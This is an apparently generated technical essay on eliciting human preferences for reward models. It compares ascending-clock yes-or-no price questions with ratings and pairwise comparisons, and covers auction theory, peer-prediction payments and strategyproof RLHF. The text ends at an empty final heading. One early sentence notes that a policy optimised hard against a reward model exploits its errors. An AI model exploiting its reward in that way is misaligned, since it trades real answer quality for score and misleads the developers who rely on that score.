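# Rising-price yes-or-no questions versus numerical ratings for eliciting human preferences for reward models

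## Three ways to ask a rater what a response is worth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models using people's judgements of the models' outputs. Nobody can write down a formula for a clear or helpful answer, so developers have people, called raters, judge sample responses. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions to guide further training of the language model.

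Raters usually judge responses in one of two ways. In a rating, the rater gives one response a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Both methods are noisy. A third method, the ascending clock, comes from auction design. A price rises in steps, and at each step a person says only whether they will stay in or leave for good. In such an auction, staying in until the price reaches one's value is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other bidders do. Raters might answer such questions more reliably than they fill in a scale, but that depends on how the answers are used in training and on what "reliable" means.

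### From a judgement to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons of model responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn a higher predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and optimising hard against it tends to exploit its mistakes instead of improving the answers.

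Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of an online course on the method. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says the cause is light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks A, which adds one record to the training set, containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

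A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Given the prompt and A it outputs a score r(A), and given the prompt and B a score r(B). To learn from the rater's choice, the developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

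Suppose that partway through training r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that the rater prefers A. The rater did choose A, so the loss for this pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability of the rater's choice would be 0.18 and the loss would be 1.70. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs, which widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses.

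The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale.

Most people still train reward models on comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the Bradley-Terry objective as the most common one for reward models, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes using it to train a reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model and human comparisons.

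Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model suits contests in which each player meets many opponents. They cite a public chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, however, a response is typically compared with one other response, once, so nobody observes how often raters would choose A over B. The gap of 1.5 in the example comes from choices on other, similar texts and from the logistic curve that the formula assumes.

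### One judgement, collected three ways

Take the two explanations of the blue sky again, and suppose that the rater scores them separately on a scale from 1 to 5. A gets a 4 and B gets a 2. The natural training objective is now squared error: the developer chooses the model's parameters to make

(r(A) − 4)² + (r(B) − 2)²

as small as possible, summed over all the rated responses. With the scores from before, 2.0 and 0.5, the error is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. Shifting both scores by the same amount now changes the loss, so ratings do fix a zero point.

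A pairwise comparison reduces the same judgement to "A is better". Many developers ask for a little more detail. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters say whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on the method, that common practice is to train on rankings, and that even early work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale reduced them to binary labels before training.

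In the clock method, the rater starts with the worse response, B, and can pay to swap it for A. Suppose the price starts at 10 cents and rises in 10-cent steps. At each price, the rater says yes or no to paying that much to have A instead of B. If the rater says yes at 10, 20 and 30 cents and no at 40, the exit price is 40 cents. If those answers are right, the most the rater would pay for the swap is at least 30 cents and less than 40.

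Rising-price questions imitate an auction that Li (2024) describes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*. Each bidder decides at each moment whether to keep bidding or to quit irrevocably, and the last one left buys the object at the current price. A bidder who values the object at 40 dollars should stay while the price is below 40 and quit once it is above. The proof is short but depends on the exact rules. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, emphasizes how small each decision is. The bidder never has to name a number, only to compare leaving now with staying one step longer. A rater working alone has no rival bidders, so some other rule, such as a random draw, has to determine whether the swap happens and at what price.

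Prices also enter training through squared error. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, take w to be the rater's willingness to pay for moving from one response to the other, and fit the reward model by minimising

(r(A) − r(B) − w)²

summed over all pairs. If the developer takes the midpoint of the clock's interval, w is 0.35 dollars. The example scores differ by 1.5, so the squared error is (1.5 − 0.35)², or about 1.32, and training would pull the two scores closer together. The Bradley-Terry loss on the same pair would push them further apart, because under that loss a wider gap in the right direction is always an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum did not use a clock. Their raters stated an amount outright, and nobody collected the money.

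### Ordinal and cardinal data

Ordinal data record which of two things is better, and cardinal data also record by how much. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with an image search for "Internet". A worker can rate an image's relevance from 0 to 100, or click on the more relevant of two images. The rating can take about a hundred values, while the click provides a single bit of information.

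Asking people for numerical scores can produce less accurate comparisons than asking them to compare directly, even though two scores contain more information than one comparison. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers on each, and randomly assigned every worker to give either numbers or comparisons. When they converted the numbers into comparisons, the results contained more errors than the direct comparisons in all seven tasks (for the two tasks without a right answer, they counted disagreements). The gap was small for guessing people's ages, at 17 per cent against 13, but very large for estimating distances between cities, at 46 per cent against 17. Workers also took longer to give numbers, with a median of 305 seconds against 84 for the city task. These results suggest that people do not compare two things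 by scoring each and subtracting.

It is also doubtful whether a rating on a five-point scale is cardinal. Whitfill and Slocum object that a response rated 5 need not be five times as good as one rated 1. Squared-error training nevertheless counts a step from 2 to 3 as much as a step from 4 to 5. The scale is also coarse. Wang and colleagues had the same pairs of responses both rated and compared, and in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the raters consistently preferred one of the two.

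Money is better in this respect, because five dollars buys five times as much as one dollar and raters use money every day. This argument assumes, as Whitfill and Slocum state, that an extra dollar is worth the same to a rater however much is already at stake. A dollar still may not be worth the same to a rich rater as to a poor one, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

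The clock and the pairwise comparison both collect yes-or-no answers, but only the clock's answers share a unit. A comparison sets A against B, and the next comparison sets two other responses against each other. On the clock, the rater weighs the swap from B to A against an amount of money, such as 30 cents, that is the same on every prompt. (Points would also work if the rater could exchange them for something at a fixed rate.) A run of such answers places the value of the swap within an interval of measurable size, which is cardinal information. Collecting it takes longer, because a clock with ten steps can take ten answers where a comparison takes one. That clock can end in eleven ways, counting the case where the rater never leaves, so it yields at most about 3.5 bits. Smaller steps narrow the interval and lengthen the run.

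Stated prices can distinguish large improvements from small ones when choice frequencies cannot. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose one response over another, but Whitfill and Slocum give two cases where this fails. In one, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters would pick the better response nearly 100 per cent of the time in both cases, so the two improvements would look equally large. In one pair from their data, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the label for the better response was 6.34. In another pair, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" acceptably but one was more formal, and the label was 0.13.

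Sun and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward picks out the same best response. That is correct for some uses. If a system generates a hundred answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the sizes of the differences between answers don't matter. But the usual training objective averages the reward over many prompts and subtracts a penalty for changing the model, and one language model has to serve all the prompts. When improving responses to one prompt makes responses to another worse, the order within each prompt isn't enough to decide which prompt to favor. Whitfill and Slocum seem to have the stronger argument here, provided that the sizes raters report are accurate enough to use.

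### Four meanings of "reliable"

Calling one way of asking more reliable than another can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

An answer is reliable in the incentive sense when the rater has reason to give it truthfully, because no other answer would leave them better off. This depends only on the rules, so it can be proved before anyone answers a question. Ordinary ratings are not reliable in this sense, because a rater on a fixed wage earns the same for a 2 as for a 4, and so has no reason to lie but also no reason to take care. Even when the rules do reward truthful answers, people may not see that they do. Li describes the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs. Ranking jobs in one's true order is for all practical purposes the best policy there, and the organisers prominently say so, but 17 per cent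 of applicants in a survey said they had submitted something else.

Consistency in the repetition sense means that the same rater gives the same answer to the same question on another occasion. Making truthfulness a dominant strategy does not guarantee this. A truthful rater can leave the clock at 40 cents on Monday and at 70 on Friday because the swap seemed worth more on Friday. Repetition is also not enough by itself, since a rater who gives every response a 3 repeats perfectly without distinguishing better responses from worse ones. Agreement between different raters is a separate quantity, because two people can each be consistent and want different things.

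An answer is reliable in the framing sense if it stays about the same when the question is presented differently. For the clock, the exit price should barely change when the price starts at 20 cents instead of 10, when it rises in 5-cent steps, or when the wording changes. For a rating, switching from a five-point to a ten-point scale should not reorder the responses. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert argues that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. If that is right, no format will remove all of the instability, because some of it is in the preferences themselves.

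In the training sense, one format is more reliable than another if it yields a better reward model. Wang and colleagues could test this for ratings and comparisons because they had both for the same responses. They scored the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The model trained on helpfulness ratings got 93.0 per cent. Plain Bradley-Terry training on the comparisons got 91.5, and a version that gave more weight to pairs with a strong preference got 92.7. The weighted version reached 93.7 when it started from the model trained on ratings. Plain comparisons did not come out ahead, contrary to what the error rates found by Shah and colleagues would suggest, but the differences are small and come from one dataset. Accuracy on tests like RewardBench, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy",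 is also only an indirect measure of progress towards the goal, which is a better language model.

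## Why it is safe to stay until the price reaches one's value

The proof that a person should stay until the rising price reaches their value, then leave, is easiest to follow alongside the proof for a sealed bid. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder secretly submits one bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey (1961) introduced this auction to economics, although stamp sellers had used it as early as 1893.

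### Two proofs of dominance

Suppose a bidder values the object at v, and the highest rival bid is m. If the bidder wins, they pay m and their payoff is v − m. If they lose, their payoff is 0. Their own bid determines whether they win but doesn't affect the price, which is the rival's bid. Their highest possible payoff is therefore the larger of v − m and 0.

Let v be the bidder's value and m the highest rival bid, which is the price the winner pays. A bidder who bids v wins when m is below v, where winning brings a gain, and loses when m is above v, where winning would bring a loss. If m equals v, winning and losing both give a payoff of zero. No other bid does better for any m, so bidding v is a dominant strategy. For example, if a bidder with a value of $40 bids $50, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and the bidder then pays more than the object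 is worth to them. Bidding $30 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $30 and $40, and the bidder then misses a gain.

In a clock auction, the same bidder gets 0 by leaving when the price is $30. Staying until the price reaches $40 means either winning at a price between $30 and $40 or leaving at $40 with 0, so it cannot turn out worse than leaving at $30. Once the price passes $40, staying can only lead to buying at a loss or leaving later with 0. The bidder should therefore stay until the price reaches $40 and then leave, whatever the rivals do.

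The clock auction and the sealed second-price auction are equivalent in theory. A bidder on the clock in effect chooses an exit price, the bidder with the highest exit price wins, and the winner pays the second-highest exit price. Vickrey used this equivalence to argue that bidding one's value is right in the sealed auction too. The proof for the clock auction is still shorter, because it doesn't require checking the rivals' possible bids one by one.

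### Obvious dominance

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned that difference into a definition. Take a strategy and any departure from it, and look at the first point where the two call for different actions. The strategy is obviously dominant if, at every such point,

best possible payoff from departing ≤ worst possible payoff from following the strategy

where "best" and "worst" range over everything the person doesn't know, including other people's moves and the outcome of any random draw. Ordinary dominance is a weaker requirement, because it compares the two strategies against the same moves by the rivals each time.

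The proof above shows that the clock passes this test. While the price is below the bidder's value, leaving gives a payoff of at most 0, and staying until the price reaches that value gives at least 0. Once the price is above the value, staying gives at most 0 and leaving gives 0.

Bidding one's true value in a second-price sealed-bid auction is not obviously dominant. Li compares bids of $10 and $11 by someone who values the object at $10. The bidder makes only one decision, so the two strategies diverge when the bid is placed. A bid of $11 might win at a price of $3, for a payoff of $7, while a bid of $10 might lose, for a payoff of $0. Truthful bidding therefore fails the test, because the best result of bidding $11 is better than the worst result of bidding $10.

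That comparison is unfair because the truthful bid would also have won at $3. To see this, the bidder has to hold the rivals' bids fixed while changing their own, then repeat the exercise for other rival bids. Economists call this contingent reasoning. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who cannot reason this way, but who knows which outcomes each action might lead to, can still recognise it as dominant.

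Someone who knows only that the winner pays no more than they bid could not tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. Yet in a third-price auction, bidding above one's value can be profitable. If the rivals bid $12 and $4, someone with a value of $10 loses by bidding $10, but wins and pays only $4 by bidding $13.

Theorem 3 of Li's 2017 paper describes which procedures make truthful play obviously dominant when money can change hands and each person ends up either in or out of some group, such as the buyers of an object. Every such procedure is a personal-clock auction, once one deletes the branches that truthful players never reach. Conversely, every personal-clock auction makes truthful play obviously dominant for some rule about who gets what. In a personal-clock auction, each person chooses repeatedly between a sure thing, such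 as leaving with nothing, and a tentative deal whose price only gets worse, rising for buyers and falling for sellers. Prices can differ between people, and a take-it-or-leave-it offer counts as a clock with one step.

The original theorem contained a small error. If a person had several ways to continue at a price that would not change again, the theorem required one of those actions to guarantee the object immediately. Li (2019), in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gives a counterexample in which a bidder facing a price of 1 first reports whether their value is exactly 1. Neither answer alone guarantees the object, but a bidder who answers no and then reports a value above 1 is certain to get it. The corrected theorem requires only that some such sequence of actions exists. The correction admits a few more procedures but no new outcomes, so it doesn't weaken the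 case for clocks.

It is less certain that obvious dominance is what makes the clock easy. Zhang describes a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to some maximum, and each receives their own number plus a large multiple of the other's. With a maximum of 10 and a multiple of 20, picking 10 is plainly best, because raising your number by 1 raises your payoff by 1, whatever the other player picks. But the worst result of picking 10 is 10, and the best result of picking 0 is 200, so picking 10 is not obviously dominant. Conversely, if White has a winning strategy in chess, that strategy is obviously dominant, yet chess is hard.

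Zhang suggests that people may instead compare neighbouring options. For example, a bidder who values an item at $3.50 might be in a sealed-bid auction that accepts only whole-dollar bids and makes no sale if there is a tie. The bidder's best bid is $4. Comparing $4 with $7 means considering rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, while comparing $4 with $5 means considering only a rival bid of $4. People in a clock auction already make these smaller comparisons as the price rises. If Zhang is right, other formats that present the comparisons one step at a time could share much of the clock's advantage, even where truthful answers are not obviously dominant.

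### One rater and a secret price

When a rater works alone, a random draw can replace the rivals. The rater again starts with response B and can pay to swap it for A. Before the clock starts, a computer draws a secret stopping price from 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100 cents, each equally likely. At each price, the rater can stay, or leave and keep B without paying. If the rater stays at a price below the secret one, the price rises by 5 cents. Once the rater stays at the secret price, the clock stops and the rater pays that price for A.

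Suppose the swap is worth 35 cents to this rater. When the price is 20 cents, leaving gives 0. Staying until 35 gives a gain of 15, 10 or 5 cents if the secret price is 20, 25 or 30, and 0 if it is higher, so even the worst outcome of staying is no worse than leaving. When the price is 40 cents, leaving still gives 0, but staying risks paying 40 cents or more for something worth 35. At 35 cents, the rater loses nothing either way. Leaving at 35 is therefore obviously dominant.

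The proof still holds when a lottery replaces the rivals, because Li's definition takes the best and worst cases over random draws as well as over other people's moves. One of the auctions in Li's experiment ends in nearly the same way. After the last rival leaves, the price keeps rising by a secretly drawn amount of up to $3, and the remaining bidder wins only by staying until it stops.

The random-price mechanism uses the same draw but asks the rater to state one number. The rater buys at the drawn price if that price is no higher than the number. The sealed-bid proof applies with the drawn price in place of m, so stating 35 cents is dominant. It is not obviously dominant, because stating 50 might lead to a purchase at 5 cents, for a gain of 30, while stating 35 might lead to no purchase.

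Both procedures give the same expected gain for the same cut-off. For a swap worth 35 cents:

| Highest price the rater accepts (cents) | Expected gain (cents) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 3.75 |
| 30 | 5.25 |
| 35 | 5.25 |
| 40 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 3.75 |
| 100 | −17.50 |

Truthful answering is dominant, meaning that no other answer earns the rater more, but dominance doesn't determine how much less the other answers earn. Here, small mistakes cost very little. Mistakenly accepting 40 cents, for example, costs the rater a quarter of a cent on average.

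The clock has a further advantage if raters distrust the developer. Suppose the developer secretly picks the price after seeing the rater's answer. Under the random-price mechanism, a rater who states 35 cents could then face a price of 35 every time, and would do better to state less. With the clock, the developer can delay the stop, but a rater who leaves at 35 never pays more than 30, and leaving earlier still gives 0. Li proves more generally that a planner can reach an outcome through obviously dominant strategies exactly when the planner can reach it with promises that each participant can check from their own observations.

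This protection makes some of the data less precise. When the clock stops before the rater leaves, the developer learns only that the swap was worth at least the stopping price. With the draw above, this happens in 30 per cent of runs for a rater who would leave at 35 cents, and in 75 per cent for one who would leave at 80. If the draw were weighted towards high prices, fewer runs would end early, but mistakes at low prices would cost even less.

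Alternatively, the developer could let the clock run until the rater leaves and reveal the secret price only afterwards. Every run would then yield an exit price, and leaving at one's value would still be dominant, but no longer obviously dominant. Suppose the clock has reached 40 cents and the rater's value is 35. The secret price might have been 5, in which case the purchase is already certain, so the best result of staying is a gain of 30 cents, while the worst result of leaving is 0. On Zhang's account, this version should still help because the rater continues to decide one step at a time.

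Laboratory evidence gives some reason to be cautious about any one-person clock. Brown, Liu and Tsoi tested a descending clock on sellers whose values the experimenters had set, in *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?* Leaving when the price reached one's value was an obviously dominant strategy, yet the clock measured values no more accurately than the random-price mechanism (BDM).

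### What the proofs assume

All these proofs assume that the rater knows what the swap is worth to them and that nothing they could learn from other people would change that value. A rater who is unsure of the value, or whose value changes with the wording of the question, has no fixed price at which to leave.

Li also writes each person's payoff as the value of what they get minus what they pay, which is linear in money. For a single purchase, the argument only needs the rater to prefer more money to less. There is then some price up to which the swap is worth buying, and the argument works with that price. Linearity matters when the developer compares amounts of money across prompts, because a rater who has already spent $20 on better responses may offer less for the next one, even though it is just as good.

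Raters usually judge many responses, and this repetition adds a complication. Li points out that when people play a game with a dominant strategy several times, the whole series usually has none. For a lone rater, the danger is that the developer will use earlier answers to set later prices. If a low exit price today lowers the range of prices tomorrow, the rater gains by leaving early today. The developer can remove this motive by drawing every stopping price independently of past answers.

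The most important assumption is that the rater has a real stake in the answers. Suppose a developer pays a rater a flat fee of $10 to answer clock questions, but never hands over the responses or collects the prices. The rater earns $10 whatever they answer, so leaving at the true value is optimal, but so is leaving at 5 cents or never leaving. The rater may still answer honestly out of habit or goodwill, but so may a rater using a five-point scale, and the clock's rules give no additional reason to be honest.

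The dominance proof applies only when bids determine what people pay and receive. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people bid between $0 and $15 for AI-generated text under the random-price mechanism. The researchers explained the rules beforehand but did not carry out the payments or hand over texts according to the bids, so the proof does not support treating those bids as measures of value. The same is true of the amounts that Whitfill and Slocum's raters stated, which were not collected.

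Charging raters real money gives them a stake in their answers only if they also want the response. Someone who never wondered why the sky is blue might honestly be unwilling to pay anything to swap a vague explanation for a good one. The clock would record a value of zero, and the reward model would learn that the two responses are equally good. A clock with real payments therefore suits people who wrote the prompts themselves and need the answers. In most paid annotation, the rater judges on behalf of another user.

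*No Bidding, No Regret* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2023) describes a mechanism for people who do want the output, in this case users who request personalised text or artwork. Users who receive the product report only whether it was worth more than a reference price. This question is a single step of a clock, asked after the user has seen the product. A learning algorithm estimates each user's value from these reports. In most rounds, the user with the highest estimate gets the product and pays the second-highest estimate. In the other rounds, a randomly chosen user gets it free and reports in the same way, so the algorithm also learns about users with low estimates.

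This guarantee is weaker than dominance. If the other users are truthful, a user's maximum total gain from misreporting grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero. The seller bears the losses from the free rounds and early mistakes. Under one assumption about how fast the algorithm learns, the total shortfall against an ideal second-price auction grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is a tenth of the total after 1,000 rounds and a hundredth after a million.

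### Careless raters and raters who steer

Even when the rater has a real stake, a private purchase rewards only a limited amount of care. Suppose a rater has not yet read the responses and thinks the swap is equally likely to be worth 5 cents or 65. Without reading, the rater does best by acting on the average, 35 cents, which earns an expected 5.25 cents on the clock described above. After reading carefully, the rater can refuse when the value is 5 cents and accept prices up to 60 cents when it is 65, which earns 9.75 cents on average. Reading is therefore worth 4.5 cents, which covers about 11 seconds for someone who values their time at $15 an hour.

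*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) identifies the same weakness in the random-price mechanism. If information about a product is too hard to get, the average of the stated values can differ from what informed people would have reported. Truthful reporting does not prevent this, because each person's honest opinion is uninformed.

Other raters may care a great deal about the finished model but want something different from it than the developer does. They might answer so as to make it write more formally, or favour one political party. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats collecting feedback as a mechanism design problem, in which the developer has to choose payment, sampling and aggregation rules that still work when people try to manipulate the result.

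The dominance proofs don't account for a rater's wish to influence the trained model. Li assumes that the mechanism describes the whole interaction between the participants, and notes that a dominant strategy often stops being dominant when they can act outside it, such as when one bidder pays another afterwards. Influence over a trained model is also a payoff from outside the mechanism. Suppose a rater gets a benefit worth 0.9 cents from every 5 cents added to the recorded value of a formal response. Under the random-price mechanism, a rater who states 50 cents instead of 35 expects to lose 1.5 cents on purchases but gains influence worth 2.7 cents. The rater therefore benefits from overstating, and because the penalties for misreporting are small, even a weak wish to steer the model is enough to make it worthwhile.

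Since carelessness and steering call for different remedies, the proposed rules for feedback mostly address one or the other.

### Paying for effort through agreement

When there is no correct answer to check against, a developer can pay raters for agreeing with each other. If the others read the responses carefully, a rater can best match them by reading carefully too. But raters can also match every time, with no effort, if they all always pick the response on the left. A good payment rule has to make that kind of agreement unprofitable.

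In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model raters who choose both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They define three properties that a payment rule should have. Judging by the properties' names, one rules out equilibria in which raters report without information, another makes truthful reporting an equilibrium, and the third concerns effort. They propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. The proposal was still a research plan at that stage, with no proven guarantees.

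Related payment rules do come with proofs, but these usually show that truthful reporting is an equilibrium. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes payments for pairwise comparisons that make truthful reporting best for each rater if the others are truthful too. With a rising price, a rater doesn't need to consider what anyone else is doing. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) pays raters according to how many pairwise comparisons they share with their peers, and acknowledges that when agreement is rewarded, raters who expect to be in the minority may hide what they think. That would be a serious problem in preference data, because the developer wants to learn minority tastes too.

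Raters' attitudes to risk also matter. Even if a rule gives truthful raters the highest average score, truthful reporting may not be the best choice for a rater who cares about the chance of reaching a bonus threshold. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, under which truthful reporting must give at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as every other strategy. They found that no existing rule meets this standard without strong assumptions. Converting scores into lottery tickets for a fixed prize can meet it, but often makes payments less sensitive to differences in effort. The paper also gives a new rule that meets the standard when raters choose between two answers.

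### Limiting the gain from steering

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care only about how the final model behaves. They use no payments, which they consider often impractical. In a small example of theirs, a rater steers the result by misreporting their preferences. Call the two relevant features of a response brevity and warmth. One rater values only brevity and the other only warmth. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, while response b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are truthful, a has a total value of 1 and b has 0.75, so the developer's algorithm picks a. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, a's apparent total drops to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75. The algorithm then picks b, and the first rater's true payoff rises from 0.5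 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can do much more damage than this, making the output of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating on a feature that no rater cares about. Ruling out such gains completely also reduces welfare. In the worst case, any method that makes truthfulness exactly dominant achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of raters. This limit comes from voting theory, where a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

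Their own method produces a better model but leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's reward function from their comparisons, takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature, and chooses the model that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five raters put weights of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 on brevity, the median is 5, and the rater at 9 can't raise it by claiming 90. The rater at 3 can only raise the median, which moves it further from what they want.

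With n comparisons from each rater and d features, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), leaving aside logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The loss in welfare is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

with a similar coverage factor on the last term. Adding raters shrinks the part of the loss that comes from using a median instead of an average, but it enlarges the part that comes from estimation error, unless each rater also answers more questions. The proof requires rewards that are linear in known features, and a set of possible models that can vary each feature independently of the others. Real language models are unlikely to satisfy that last condition, since a longer answer, for example, tends to be both more complete and less brief. The method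 also does nothing about careless raters, who have no stake in the result.

Payments can reduce steering without the restriction to medians. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to decisions that affect many people. Each person's payment depends on how their presence changes the total cost to everyone else, so maximising one's own payoff also serves the group. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine this mechanism with pairwise comparisons. A planner asks each person K comparison questions, estimates their costs with the Bradley-Terry model, and uses the estimates to compute the decision and the payments. Because the estimates contain errors, a person may still gain by lying, but with high probability the gain is at most proportional to 1/√K, again ignoring logarithmic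 factors.

They tested the rule on a simulated electricity market, in which households reduce their heating or cooling when the grid needs it. After 1,000 questions per household, a household that overstated its cost parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22 in utility when the planner paid households their reported costs, but at most 0.01 under VCG.

Applying this to reward models would be difficult. The planner has to pay real money, and the payments need not balance. Costs have to be linear in d known features, and the theorem requires asking each person more than d(d+1)/2 questions. With ten features, that means more than 55 questions per rater. With the 4,096 numbers that a mid-sized language model might use to represent a text, it means more than eight million. The model also leaves out effort, so it assumes that people know their preferences well enough to answer. *VickreyFeedback* (Zhang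 and Duan, 2024) does apply a second-price rule to preference data for language models, but it pays the models that supply responses, not the people who judge them. Landolt and colleagues suggest ascending auctions as one alternative to explore, because of VCG's problems with budget balance and revenue.

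## When the rater's value is uncertain or depends on the framing

Every proof so far assumes that the rater knows exactly what the better response is worth to them, such as 35 cents on the one-person clock. Few raters know the value that precisely. Some are unsure how useful the better response will be, and others have no figure in mind until asked for one. The proofs may be barely affected or fail completely, depending on where the uncertainty comes from.

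### A swap worth 10 or 60 cents

Suppose response A contains code that the rater can't test before buying. The swap is worth 60 cents to the rater if the code works and 10 cents if it doesn't, and the rater thinks the two are equally likely. The clock and its secret stopping price are the same as before.

The average value is 35 cents. For a rater who cares only about the average gain, leaving at 35 is still the best plan. It earns 5.25 cents on average, the same as when the swap was certain to be worth 35. This is the average of a 2.25-cent loss if the code fails and a 12.75-cent gain if it works.

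However, obvious dominance fails if we measure outcomes by what the swap turns out to be worth. At a price of 20 cents, leaving gives 0, while staying until 35 might mean paying 30 cents for something worth 10, a loss of 20. The worst result of following the plan is therefore below the best result of departing from it. Leaving at 20 isn't obviously dominant either, because staying might mean paying 20 cents for something worth 60. Ordinary dominance also fails, because a rater who knew how the code would perform would leave at 10 in one case and at 60 in the other, and no single exit price is best in both.

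The proof works again if we replace the uncertain value with its average, because the expected gain at each secret price is then the same as for a swap known to be worth 35 cents. So with the clock, the rater still doesn't have to reason about the price, but does have to average the possible values without help. A rater who focuses on the worst case will leave near 10 cents, and one who focuses on the best case will stay until nearly 60.

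Averaging also requires probabilities. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian, and *Knightian Auctions* studies bidders who have this kind of uncertainty about their own values. It proves that no dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee significantly more welfare than giving the good to a random bidder. The theorem is about who gets the good, but a similar problem arises in measurement. A rater who knows only that the swap is worth between 10 and 60 cents has no single price at which to leave.

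Even a label that is correct on average is still a problem for the developer. If half of such swaps turn out to be worth 10 cents and half 60, a label of 35 cents is correct on average. But the reward model is then trained on the same label for working code and broken code, and learns to score them alike.

### Learning from other people's exits

Suppose three people bid for the same answer on a shared price clock, and the answer matters to all of them in the same way, as advice on a drug interaction might. Each estimates its value from different evidence, and the answer is worth the average of the three estimates to whoever gets it. One bidder's estimate is 60 cents.

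While nobody has left, each bidder can plan to stay until the price reaches their own estimate. If a bidder following this rule leaves at 12 cents, the others learn that this bidder's estimate was 12. The bidder whose estimate is 60 should now plan to leave at (12 + 60 + 60)/3, or 44 cents. The second 60 stands for the remaining rival's estimate, which must also be 60 if that rival follows the same rule and leaves at 44.

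But the person who left at 12 may be timid and always leave at half their estimate. In that case their estimate was 24, and the right exit price is 48. The best exit price depends on how the others play, so no fixed exit price is dominant.

Milgrom and Weber (1982) wrote the classic analysis of auctions like this. *Auctions and Information Acquisition* (Compte and Jehiel, 2005) summarises it as showing that the clock and the sealed bid stop being equivalent because they convey different information about what the other bidders know. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions* (Chung and Ely, 2019) states that truthful bidding is dominant only if values are private, meaning that people already have all the information relevant to their own preferences.

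A lone rater facing a random price avoids this problem as long as the price is drawn independently of the responses. A developer could easily break that condition by accident, for example by having the software use higher prices for pairs that an existing reward model scores far apart. A high price would then be evidence that A is much better than B, and a rater who noticed this would stay longer as the price climbed. As a result, the exit prices would partly repeat the existing model's scores.

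### Reading costs time

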